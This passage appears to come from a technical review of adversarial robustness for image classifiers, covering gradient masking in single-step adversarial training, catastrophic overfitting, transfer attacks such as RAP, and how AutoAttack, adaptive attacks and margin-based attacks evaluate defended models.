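Hoang and colleagues fixed the purifier's random noise in advance and let the attacker know it, which removes the need for EOT and makes the test demanding in that respect. But all the attacks that account for the purifier treat its 232 steps as the identity in the backward pass. Running 200 attack steps instead of 20 gave 67.9% on a sample of 1,000 images. This suggests that more steps of the same attack would achieve little, but it doesn't show that the identity approximation gives the attack a good direction.

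Hoang and colleagues chose the identity because the purifier's projections and repeated optimisation make it hard to differentiate. An attacker could still average gradients over the intermediate images or train a network to imitate the purifier, neither of which requires differentiating through the purifier itself. Until someone tries these attacks, 69.08% is only an upper bound, and the true figure could be far lower.

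### Perturbing the image before the attacker does

A defender who controls the original image can also move first, an approach that Moon and colleagues call preemptive image robustification. The owner of a photograph, for instance, could alter it slightly before publishing it. In its basic form, the defender's problem is

minimise over p the maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(x + p + δ, y)

with a limit on the size of p. This has the same structure as adversarial training, except that the defender changes the image and leaves the weights alone. Suppose a one-pixel image has a value of 0, and the model classifies values from −4 to 10 correctly. An attacker with a budget of 5 can reach −5 and cause an error. If the owner first moves the pixel to 3, the attacker can reach only values between −2 and 8, all of which the model gets right.

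The attacker sees the finished image x + p and acts last, so they have no later correction to differentiate or approximate. An ordinary strong attack centred on x + p is therefore the right test. The defender still has to estimate the inner maximum, and an image that resists a short PGD attack may fail against a longer one. The approach also can't help with images already attacked when they reach the defender, which are the ones Hedge Defense and the purifiers try to repair.

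## Why do defences built on single-step attacks fail, and does the second perturbation add to the problem?

Iterative attacks are well established to defeat many models trained on single-step attacks, even without a second perturbation. Whether a second perturbation makes defence harder still is a separate question, and the claim that bilevel attacks are hard to defend against conflates the two. Testing for an added effect requires comparing two iterative attacks on the same defended model, one with the second perturbation and one without.

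### How single-step training hides the gradient

Adversarial training aims for a low loss at the worst perturbation in the box. A defender who uses FGSM as the inner attack only gets a low loss at the one point FGSM returns. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, point out that a model can achieve this by becoming robust, so that the loss is low throughout the box, or by having a loss that bends sharply close to each image, so that the gradient there points in a useless direction and FGSM returns a harmless perturbation. The second outcome is a form of gradient masking. The training loss is low either way, so the defender can't tell from it which kind of model they have.

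A one-pixel image shows the effect. Suppose the budget is 8, the model chooses between two labels, and the loss depends on the change δ as follows:

- J(δ) = 0.55 + 0.05δ for δ below −1
- J(δ) = 0.4 − 0.1δ for δ between −1 and 1
- J(δ) = 0.2 + 0.1δ for δ above 1

The model is wrong when the loss exceeds 0.69. At the clean image the loss is 0.4, and a small bend in the loss curve makes the slope negative there. FGSM therefore jumps to δ = −8, where the loss is only 0.15, and misses the error at δ = 8, where the loss is 1.0.

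Tramèr and colleagues found this pattern in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on a single-step attack, and in an Inception-ResNet v2 they trained the same way themselves. The attack was a variant of FGSM that moves the image towards the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The table gives error rates on 10,000 images with a budget of 16/256.

| Model under attack | Examples made on the model itself | Most effective examples from another model |
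|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, normal training | 69.6% | 43.8% |
| Inception v3, single-step training | 26.6% | 36.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, normal training | 50.7% | 38.0% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, single-step training | 21.4% | 31.0% |

An attacker who uses a model's own gradients should do better than one who uses another model's. This was true for the normally trained networks but not for the two trained on single-step attacks. Examples made on those two models were also weak against other models. On Inception v4, examples from the normally trained Inception v3 caused an error rate of 39.2%, compared with 31.1% for examples from the adversarially trained version. Training had weakened the attack itself as well as making the model better at resisting it.

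The average gradient was larger in the adversarially trained Inception v3 than in the normal one (0.17 against 0.10), so it had not simply vanished. But a single gradient step was a less accurate approximation of a multi-step attack, as the average cosine similarity between the two perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

### A small random step first

The same work introduced R+FGSM, which moves away from the clean image before computing a gradient. *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library of attacks, gives it in this form, where r is random noise from a normal distribution:

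x′ = x + α · sign(r)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇J(x′, y))

The two steps together can't exceed the budget, and the attack still needs only one gradient. In the one-pixel example with α = 4, the random step goes to 4 or −4 with equal probability. The slope is positive at both points, so the gradient step either moves from 4 to 8, which fools the model, or from −4 back to the clean image. R+FGSM therefore succeeds half the time, while FGSM never does.

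R+FGSM uses part of its perturbation budget on random noise. If α is half of ε, the two steps cancel at every pixel where they have opposite signs. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless report that R+FGSM significantly outperforms FGSM at the same budget. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, takes its higher success on the two adversarially trained Inception networks as a further sign of gradient masking, since a random step shouldn't help if the gradient is sound. But R+FGSM also beat FGSM on normally trained models, so that inference needs some care. The loss of those models must be somewhat uneven near the image too.

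Taking more steps doesn't guarantee that an attack succeeds. In the one-pixel example, an attack that starts from the clean image with steps of 1 moves to δ = −1 and stays near a small peak there, where the loss is at most 0.5. PGD with a random start reaches δ = 8 whenever it starts above 1, which happens 7 times in 16, so ten restarts would almost certainly find the error. Real images have many more directions, and iterative attacks usually get past this kind of masking. But *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes an ensemble that picks its models at random and kept about 65% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD with five restarts, when the attack did not average over the random choice. AutoAttack reduced the ensemble's accuracy to slightly below the average robust accuracy of its members.

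To address this, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples made on other, fixed models to the training data. The model being trained can't weaken these examples by distorting its own loss. They show that the resulting model has bounded error against a future transfer attack if that attack is not much stronger on average than those used in training. Their Inception-ResNet v2 won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences, in which other entrants attacked it without seeing its weights. The limit on attack strength is relevant to RAP's later attack on the same kind of model.

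### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can also work for a while and then fail suddenly. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, a model's accuracy under PGD collapses, often to zero, while the model still classifies FGSM examples correctly. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) tracked the loss on FGSM and PGD examples while training a network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM. Early on, both attacks raised the loss by similar amounts. By the end, PGD raised it far more, whereas the gap stayed small throughout in a network trained with PGD. A defender can therefore detect the collapse by running PGD periodically during training.

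Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that starting the inner FGSM attack from a random point in the box instead of the clean image could prevent it. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255, tested with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts.

| Inner attack during training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 min |
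| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 min |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 min |

The first model had some robustness earlier in training. When Wong and colleagues stopped its training early, its robust accuracy was 38.86%, though its clean accuracy was only 71.14%.

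In their abstract, they call FGSM with a random start "as effective as PGD-based training". This holds against the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported, but that figure came from a different network and a weaker test. With the same training speed-ups, seven-step PGD was 4.6 points better than the best FGSM version and took five to six times as long. Single-step training is well worth using here for the time it saves, but it isn't a full substitute for PGD.

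### Why a random start helps the defender

R+FGSM uses randomness to get around masking, and a random start in training seems to stop masking from developing. Wong and colleagues suggested that FGSM from the clean image trains the model on too narrow a set of perturbations, since it almost always changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) suggests instead that a random start helps because it makes the final perturbation shorter on average, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance.

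Suppose each pixel's perturbation starts at a random value between −ε and ε, takes a step of size α in a direction unrelated to its start, and is then clipped to the budget. The typical Euclidean length of the full perturbation, relative to plain FGSM, is about 0.82 for α = ε and 0.89 for α = 1.25ε. For α = 2ε it is exactly 1, because a step that large takes every pixel to the limit from any start. The two FGSM versions with zero robust accuracy in the table are the two that produce full-length perturbations.

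This pattern doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because a full-length perturbation also has every pixel at the limit. However, *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) reports that FGSM from the clean image doesn't overfit catastrophically with a step of only 4/255. This favours the explanation based on length, because a smaller step makes the perturbations shorter but no more varied.

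Random starts don't permanently solve the problem. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that random starts delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. At a budget of 16/255, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports 22.24% robust accuracy for FGSM training with a random start, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training.

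*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that the random start isn't essential. In its experiment, training used FGSM from the clean image and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the collapse began. The model overfitted and recovered several times but ended up robust, while ordinary training with random starts collapsed after about 15,000 batches. On this account, a random start helps because it lets the model recover, and a few batches of iterative training do this more reliably.

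### Adding RAP to the same iterative attack

A perfectly solved RAP can't beat a perfectly solved plain attack on the same model. The second perturbation can therefore add to a defender's problem only by improving transfer to other models or by improving an imperfect search.

Qin and colleagues tested transfer to defended models with an ensemble of four normally trained surrogates, averaging their logits. The base attack again combined momentum, translations and resizing, with a budget of 16/255. The table shows untargeted success with and without late-start RAP.

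| Defence of the target | Base attack | With RAP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step training, Inception v3 | 68.1% | 86.5% | +18.4 |
| Ensemble adversarial training, Inception-ResNet v2 | 50.9% | 72.3% | +21.4 |
| Multi-step training, Euclidean limit of 0.5, ResNet-50 | 42.5% | 59.5% | +17.0 |
| Multi-step training, max-norm limit of 4/255, ResNet-50 | 32.4% | 34.4% | +2.0 |
| Feature denoising, trained at 16/255, ResNet-152 | 44.1% | 44.4% | +0.3 |

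Qin and colleagues describe both Inception-family targets as products of ensemble adversarial training. Judging by its name, though, the Inception v3 appears to be the single-step model in which Tramèr and colleagues found gradient masking. The Inception-ResNet v2 was trained with their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, which they proposed because it needs less compute than training on a stronger attack. So neither target was trained on long iterative attacks.

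The large gain on the third model doesn't contradict this, because the attack was far outside the range that model was trained on. Its training covered perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5, while a max-norm budget of 16/255 allows lengths dozens of times greater on an ImageNet photograph.

RAP's gains nearly vanish on the last two models. They stay small with stronger base attacks, at 0.8 to 2.1 points on the max-norm model and 0.3 to 1.0 points on the one with feature denoising. The test set has 1,000 images, so a gain of 0.3 points is about three images.

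Feature denoising adds blocks to the network that replace each feature with a weighted average of features across the whole image. Qin and colleagues suggest that these blocks smooth the decision boundary, which makes it harder to leave a poor local peak, and that an attack budget equal to the training budget leaves too little room. When they raised the attack budget to 20/255, RAP increased success from 48.3% to 50.7%, a gain of 2.4 points. But RAP gained only 2 points against the max-norm ResNet-50, where the attack budget was four times the training budget, so a limited attack budget can't be the only reason for the small gains.

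The choice of surrogates is a more likely limit. None of the four was adversarially trained, and in the ensemble experiments of Chen and colleagues, attacks on robust targets did much better once the surrogates included robust networks. The low success rates therefore show that RAP did little to help examples transfer from ordinary networks to networks trained on multi-step attacks, not that these targets are robust at 16/255. Some of the successes are probably images that the targets misclassify even without an attack.

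Targeted attacks remained difficult even on the weaker defences. RAP raised the base attack's targeted success rate from 0.8% to 9.7% on the single-step Inception v3 and from 0.0% to 4.1% on the Inception-ResNet v2. For the strongest base attack, which mixes in other photographs, RAP raised the rate from 17.2% to 34.4% on the first model and from 12.2% to 26.0% on the second.

RAP does raise success on the Inception-family targets, but comparing it with another way of strengthening the attack makes it look less like a special threat to defences. Averaging gradients over five copies of the image, each with its pixel values scaled differently, brought untargeted success to 90.0% and 79.6% without a second perturbation. That beats the base attack with RAP on both targets, and it takes about 2,000 gradients per surrogate instead of 2,800. Adding RAP to the averaging raised success further, to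 96.5% and 91.5%.

Qin and colleagues also attacked an undefended transformer, ViT-B/16, using a slightly different set of four surrogates. RAP raised the base attack's untargeted success from 46.2% to 73.2%. This 27-point gain is larger than the gain on any defended model. RAP seems to help when the target differs from the surrogates and the base attack has room to improve, whether or not the target is defended.

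Qin and colleagues also tested the adversarially trained models with two kinds of preprocessing. With a purifier called NRP, the base attack succeeded on 23.1% of images against the Inception v3 trained on single-step attacks, and adding RAP lowered this to 22.7%. Across four models and three base attacks, RAP raised the success rate by an average of 0.8 percentage points. None of these attacks was adapted to the purifier.

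Random resizing and padding by the defender offered much less protection. RAP still added 9.1 points on average, perhaps because the attacks already use random resizing when computing gradients. On the max-norm ResNet-50, this defence raised the success of the attack with RAP from 34.4% to 45.8%, which may be because the model makes more mistakes on resized, padded images.

### Training with a second perturbation

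Defenders have used second perturbations too, mostly to get some of the benefit of multi-step training at lower cost. Chang, He and Li (2018), in *Efficient Two-Step Adversarial Defense for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a method called e2SAD, which works as follows:

1. Take an FGSM step from the clean image x to get a first adversarial example, x₁.
2. Take another signed step from x₁ to a second example, x₂, where the model's output probabilities should differ as much as possible from those at x₁.
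3. Update the weights to lower the loss on x and x₁ and to bring the outputs at x₁ and x₂ closer together.

The second step is based on the idea that a model should give consistent answers throughout the neighbourhood of an image. A higher loss on the correct label doesn't always mean an error. With three labels, a model that gives the correct one a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.3 each classifies the image correctly. If it instead gives the correct label 0.45 and the others 0.55 and 0, it misclassifies the image but has a lower loss.

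As printed, the second step is flawed because its gradient is zero. It measures the difference between the outputs at x₁ and at a nearby point by their cross-entropy, and takes the gradient at x₁ itself. With the first output held fixed, cross-entropy is lowest when the two outputs are equal, as they are at x₁. Either the code computes something else, or rounding errors determine the gradient's signs and the step is close to random.

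On handwritten digits with a perturbation budget of 0.3, a network trained with e2SAD kept 86.3% accuracy under 30 steps of I-FGSM, compared with 9.7% for FGSM training and 94.1% for I-FGSM training. All three used softened training labels. Generating the training examples took two gradients per image for e2SAD and 30 for I-FGSM training. However, examples transferred from a normally trained network reduced the e2SAD network's accuracy to 86.8%, almost as low as the attack using its own gradients did. The same kind of comparison exposed masking in the Inception networks.

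Results on house-number photographs give another reason for caution. They used a budget of 24/255.

| Attack | FGSM training | I-FGSM training | e2SAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78.4% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| I-FGSM, 10 steps | 4.6% | 32.3% | 33.3% |
| I-FGSM, 20 steps | 4.0% | 31.7% | 40.2% |
| I-FGSM, 30 steps | 3.9% | 31.5% | 38.7% |

e2SAD's accuracy rose by seven points when the number of attack steps doubled, although a longer attack should do at least as well as a shorter one. Chang and colleagues divide the budget by the number of steps to get the step size, so the longer attacks take smaller steps and may get stuck at local maxima of the loss. They also started every I-FGSM attack from the clean image, without restarts. e2SAD's lowest accuracy under attack, 33.3%, is the tightest upper bound on its robustness, and it is less than two points above the lowest for I-FGSM training. The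 second step clearly improves on FGSM training in these tests, but PGD with several random starts might find many more errors.

### Better starting perturbations

Later methods kept the single gradient step but looked for a better starting point. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* observes that training on two steps of PGD amounts to FGSM from an adversarial starting perturbation. Its method gets such a start without an extra gradient by reusing a perturbation from earlier in training. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) surveys several related methods. One trains a generator network to produce a starting perturbation for each image. Another keeps a few perturbations that work on many images, because storing one for each image takes a lot of memory. Storing one for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images at 224 ×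 224 pixels would take about 193 billion numbers.

*Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* found that starting perturbations tailored to each image can give more robust models than random ones. Its own method still uses random starting perturbations, combined with a suitable step size and a regulariser, because they gave comparable robustness with less computation.

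*Batch-in-Batch* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) makes several copies of each training image and spreads out their starting perturbations. With four copies and a budget of 8, for example, it divides each pixel's perturbation range, from −8 to 8, into four bands and starts each copy in a different band. It attacks all the copies and then, in the most successful version, trains only on those the model gets wrong. The table gives accuracy under 50 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. N-FGSM is a form of FGSM training with stronger starting noise and no clipping.

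| Training method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 44.82% | 42.03% | 23.75% |
| N-FGSM with Batch-in-Batch | 47.11% | 55.37% | 23.14% |
| PGD, ten steps | 46.33% | 51.64% | 25.23% |
| PGD with Batch-in-Batch | 49.61% | 59.38% | 23.44% |

The method helps most on SVHN and slightly hurts on CIFAR-100, where discarding examples may do more harm because there are fewer images per class. With four copies, single-step training takes about twice as long as plain N-FGSM, and the combination beats ordinary ten-step PGD training on two of the three datasets. All these accuracy figures may be somewhat too high, because Wu and colleagues report the best robust accuracy each model reached on the test set.

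The spread-out starting perturbations account for only a minor part of the improvement, and choosing which examples to train on appears to matter more. When Wu and colleagues used ordinary random starts instead on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, robust accuracy fell only from 29.14% to 28.91% with N-FGSM and from 33.36% to 32.52% with PGD. The small drop is unsurprising because random points in a 3,072-dimensional space are already far apart. With four copies, dividing the range into bands increases the typical distance between two starts by only about 15%.

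You and Lee leave the inner attack alone and change the loss used to update the weights. Write f for the logits, Δf for the change that the perturbation causes in them, and g for the gradient of the clean loss with respect to the logits. They minimise

J(x, y) + g · Δf + ¼‖Δf‖²

which is never lower than the loss on the perturbed image, because cross-entropy can curve only so much as the logits change. If the correct label's logit falls from 2 to 0 while its only rival rises from 0 to 2, the actual loss is 2.13 and the bound is 2.60. Minimising the bound also penalises any large change in the output, even one that leaves the label correct. You and Lee report better robustness when they add it to existing single-step methods, with little extra training time. But the bound covers only the perturbation the inner attack found. If masking makes that perturbation harmless, both the loss and the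 bound can be low while a worse perturbation exists elsewhere in the box.

e2SAD, Batch-in-Batch and You and Lee's method use a first perturbation to find a better training example. None of them trains on examples from a bilevel transfer attack such as RAP or BMAT, and it isn't obvious that doing so would help. As an inner attack on the model being trained, RAP would be no stronger than a well-solved PGD attack and would take far more computation. A defender worried about transfer attacks could instead generate RAP examples once, on other, fixed models, and add them to the training data, as ensemble adversarial training does with simpler attacks.

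## Should these attacks be used to measure a model's robustness?

Defenders still need to measure a model's robustness after adversarial training. Any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and transfer attacks such as RAP and BMAT tend to give loose bounds because they use the gradients of a different model from the one being tested.

### When a transfer attack fails

A transfer attack can fail because the target is robust or because the attacker has the wrong surrogate. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, tested four variants of adversarial training whose accuracy differs enormously between attacks. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, with the transfer and PGD figures calculated from the attacks' success rates.

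| Defence | Clean images | PGD examples from ordinary networks | PGD on the model itself | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 89.11% | 72.48% | 36.46% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 88.89% | 68.64% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral training | 90.73% | 90.77% | 60.95% | 36.61% |
| Sensible training | 91.51% | 90.10% | 59.86% | 34.19% |

The models did almost as well on the transferred examples as on clean images. Someone who ran only that test would have estimated their robust accuracy at close to 90%, when it is at most about 36%.

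In their 2020 study of adaptive attacks, Tramèr and colleagues explain that even a separately trained copy of the target may be a poor surrogate, because two networks with the same design can develop very different internal representations if their training starts from different weights. They estimate that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so these attacks usually can't disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%, even if it is false. A more transferable attack brings the measured robustness closer to the true value, but its failure still doesn't show that the target is robust.

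### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, the usual white-box test, comes from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines four attacks whose settings are fixed in advance:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD on a second loss, the difference of logits ratio, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that produces an error, again aimed at nine wrong labels.
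- Square Attack, a random search that makes up to 5,000 queries and uses only the model's scores.

Auto-PGD adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with a step size of twice the budget and halves it at set checkpoints if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled. After each halving it restarts from the best image so far, so its later phases also search around an already-perturbed input.

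The second loss deals with a weakness of cross-entropy. Multiplying all of a model's logits by 1,000 changes none of its predictions, but it can make the model so confident that the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero. In its untargeted form, the difference of logits ratio is

(largest wrong logit − correct logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

Multiplying every logit by the same positive number doesn't change the predicted class, but it can change how well an attack that uses cross-entropy works. On one CIFAR-10 model, Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and that dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD much more effective.

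An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The combined robust accuracy therefore can't exceed the lowest of the four, and it is lower when the other attacks succeed on images that the strongest one misses. *SDM* (Liu, Hu et al., 2026) measured this overlap on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. PGD succeeded on 56.55% of images and C&W, an attack with a different loss, on 56.28%. Together they succeeded on 58.12%, because each found errors that the other missed. Two attacks that fail for the same reason would add nothing to each other, so Square Attack is useful even when it is the weakest of the four, since it doesn't depend on gradients that a defence may have masked.

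Croce and Hein tested over 50 models from 35 papers with AutoAttack. For nearly all of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points. They say it is a minimum test for new defences, not the ultimate attack. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models. But *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that some newer attacks do better without combining several methods.

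### Attacks built for one defence

A fixed set of attacks can't cover every defence. In an adaptive evaluation, the evaluator studies how a particular defence works, identifies what could make an attack on it fail, and designs an attack that avoids the problem. Tramèr and colleagues did this for thirteen published defences, almost all of which had already been tested with some form of adaptive attack, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They conclude that this work can't be automated.

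One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image can alter which values are kept, so the loss consists of small plateaus with jumps between them. The gradient describes the slope of the current plateau but not the jumps, so PGD moves around without making steady progress. The defence's inventors had also tested it with examples transferred from a separately trained copy, which they called the strongest black-box attack.

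Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the overall slope around each image from 20,000 random perturbations per step. After 100 steps, the accuracy of the ordinary version fell from a claimed 13.1% to 0%, and that of an adversarially trained version from 50.0% to 0.16%. The defence had made adversarial training worse. (Their printed formula averages gradients, while their text describes measuring differences in the loss. Only the second method would register the jumps.)

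This attack uses temporary perturbations much as EOT does, and here they help against the same model that supplies the information. They make a failing search work, but the attack requires about two million evaluations of the model per image.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2019 checklist for evaluators that includes using adaptive attacks, trying a varied set of attacks, and checking that each has converged. AutoAttack runs a varied set of attacks and adjusts their step sizes automatically, but someone still has to design the adaptive attack.

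### Margin Decomposition

PGD missed about half of the errors that AutoAttack found on the four models in the first table, although nothing was obviously wrong with their gradients. PGD beat FGSM, an unlimited budget produced errors on every image, and random sampling found no errors that PGD had missed. Ma and colleagues traced the problem to the two parts of the margin loss,

z_max − z_y

where z_y is the correct label's logit and z_max is the highest wrong logit. An attack can raise this margin by raising z_max or by lowering z_y. If the two aims pull a pixel in opposite directions, the larger gradient wins, even when the other direction leads to an error. Ma and colleagues call this imbalanced gradients.

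Suppose an image has one pixel, the model chooses between two labels, and the budget is 2.

| Change δ | Correct logit | Wrong logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 4 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The logits change linearly between these points. At δ = 0, moving right lowers the correct logit by 1 per unit and the wrong logit by 0.5, so the margin rises to the right. A gradient attack on the margin therefore moves to δ = 2, where the model is still correct. An attack that tries only to raise the wrong logit moves left and finds the error at δ = −2.

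The Margin Decomposition attack is a two-stage attack, not a bilevel one. For the first 20 steps, it raises z_max alone on some restarts and lowers z_y alone on others. For the remaining 80, it raises the full margin, starting from where the first stage ended. In each stage, the step size starts at twice the budget and gradually shrinks.

On the model trained with adversarial interpolation, this lowered robust accuracy to 45.07%, compared with 73.05% for PGD with five restarts. Even with 100 restarts of 400 steps each, PGD only lowered accuracy to 70.70% on 1,000 images. Adding momentum made PGD slightly less effective on three of the four models, perhaps because it reinforces the misleading direction.

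Ma and colleagues tested the order of the stages on the same model. The table converts their success rates into robust accuracy.

| Version of the attack | Any wrong label | Each wrong label in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Single logits, then full margin | 45.07% | 37.54% |
| Single logits only | 45.72% | 37.69% |
| Full margin, then single logits | 47.08% | 38.78% |

Reversing the stages weakens the attack by two points in one version and by just over one in the other. This supports the idea that the first stage finds better starting points for optimising the margin. But the full-margin stage adds less than a point, so most of the advantage over PGD comes from attacking the logits separately, and targeting each wrong label in turn matters more than the order of the stages.

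Ma and colleagues also have good evidence on the cause. Label smoothing, a training method that discourages full confidence in the correct label, also pushes the logits of the wrong classes towards equality and so flattens their gradients. When they added it to standard adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32% to 51.15%. Accuracy under Margin Decomposition went from 44.70% to 44.54%, so the apparent improvement was entirely due to PGD failing to find adversarial examples.

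On six of 17 defences, Margin Decomposition brought accuracy more than two points below the best of four other untargeted attacks. AutoAttack was much harder to improve on. When Ma and colleagues replaced two of its four attacks with their own versions, accuracy fell on 13 of the 17 models, but never by more than 0.4 points. Margin Decomposition is thus most useful as a check on PGD, and an untargeted run can still miss many errors. On the adversarial-interpolation model, it left accuracy at 45.07%, which was 8.6 points higher than AutoAttack did.

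### Different objectives for attacker and defender

Even a perfect search can miss a misclassified input if it maximises the wrong quantity, such as cross-entropy. With ten labels, a cross-entropy above 2.30 guarantees an error, because the correct label has a probability below one-tenth and some other label must have more. A cross-entropy below 0.69 guarantees a correct answer. Between these values, the loss alone doesn't determine whether the model is right.

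*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three labels. The input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), and the scores for labels 1, 2 and 3 are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The clean input is (0, −1), the correct label is 1, and the perturbation's Euclidean length can be at most 0.8.

| Input | Score 1 (correct) | Score 2 | Score 3 | Cross-entropy |
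|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, (0, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Highest cross-entropy, (0, −0.2) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Highest margin, (0.57, −0.43) | 0.43 | −0.57 | 0.57 | 0.92 |

The attack on cross-entropy uses the whole allowed perturbation to lower the correct label's score, but the model still classifies the input correctly. The attack on the margin lowers that score less but raises label 3's score above it. The attacker has to trade one change against the other here because the limit is Euclidean. If each number could change by 0.8 separately, the attacker could make both changes fully, and attacking either loss would cause an error.

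The problem also occurs on real images with a max-norm limit. Liu, Hu and colleagues show two perturbed versions of one CIFAR-10 image, both within a limit of 8/255. The version that fooled the model had a lower cross-entropy (1.057) than the version that didn't (1.196). On one adversarially trained network, they found 190 images where PGD failed and C&W succeeded, although the PGD versions had a higher cross-entropy on average.

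In standard adversarial training, the attacker raises the same loss that the defender lowers, which makes it a zero-sum game. Robey and colleagues argue that the two need different objectives. Cross-entropy suits the defender because, suitably scaled, it is never lower than the error rate, so pushing it down limits the errors. Raising an upper limit guarantees the attacker nothing. Their attacker therefore maximises

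the largest value of z_j − z_y, over every wrong label j and every allowed perturbation

If this value is positive, the perturbation that achieves it causes an error. If it is negative, no allowed perturbation does.

Training is then strictly bilevel. When someone measures a finished model's robustness, the weights are fixed and only the attacker's inner level remains. The resulting attack, BETA (Best Targeted Attack), raises the margin for each wrong label separately and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. BETA has no second perturbation, so its results aren't evidence for attacks like RAP.

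Robey and colleagues ran BETA for 30 steps per label on nine of the top CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench. Robust accuracy under BETA was 0.03 to 0.17 points higher than under AutoAttack, so BETA found slightly fewer errors on every model. It was 5.11 times faster on average, probably more because it takes fewer steps than because of the new formulation. Running 30 steps for each of nine labels requires 270 gradients, while AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks can take 1,900 steps in total before Square Attack begins. Targeted Auto-PGD with the same 30 steps matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine models. Gradient attacks already work well on these models, so the close agreement between BETA and AutoAttack doesn't show that BETA could replace AutoAttack on a model with masked gradients.

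SDM, the attack that Liu, Hu and colleagues propose, optimises the margin in stages. It first lowers the correct label's probability, then starts from that result and lowers the probability of the second-most likely label, the third, and so on, to leave more for the leading wrong label. With 500 steps, it succeeded on 54.30% of CIFAR-10 images, averaged over four defences, compared with 49.26% for PGD and 52.47% for C&W. So changing the loss accounts for much of the gain over PGD, and the stages may account for the rest. Auto-PGD did slightly better than SDM on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 16/255 and above. Liu, Hu and colleagues report that SDM performs about as well as AutoAttack and that the two together find more errors than either alone.

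### Does the path of an attack predict robustness?

Flatness-based attacks use the shape of the loss to judge how well an example will work. In an August 2026 study, Durgule asked whether evaluators can also use the shape of the loss along PGD's path to judge how robust a model is. He trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, once normally and twice with adversarial training, at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The table gives each model's accuracy under 20 steps of PGD with three restarts.

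| Training | Clean images | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule then recorded one PGD path for each of 3,000 correctly classified images per model. At every step he noted the loss, the similarity between successive gradients, and whether the model had made its first error.

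At a budget of 0.1, the two adversarially trained models had similar losses at the end of the path (0.388 and 0.440). We'd expect this, because their accuracies at that budget differ by only 2.3 points. Durgule compares these losses with a 60-point gap in the models' robust accuracy and concludes that the loss curve is a poor guide to robustness, but that gap occurs at a budget of 0.2, and he recorded the paths at 0.1.

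The gradients are better evidence for his conclusion. At the first step, the average similarity was 0.758 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2, although the models were almost equally robust at that budget. A steady gradient direction therefore doesn't indicate whether a model is robust.

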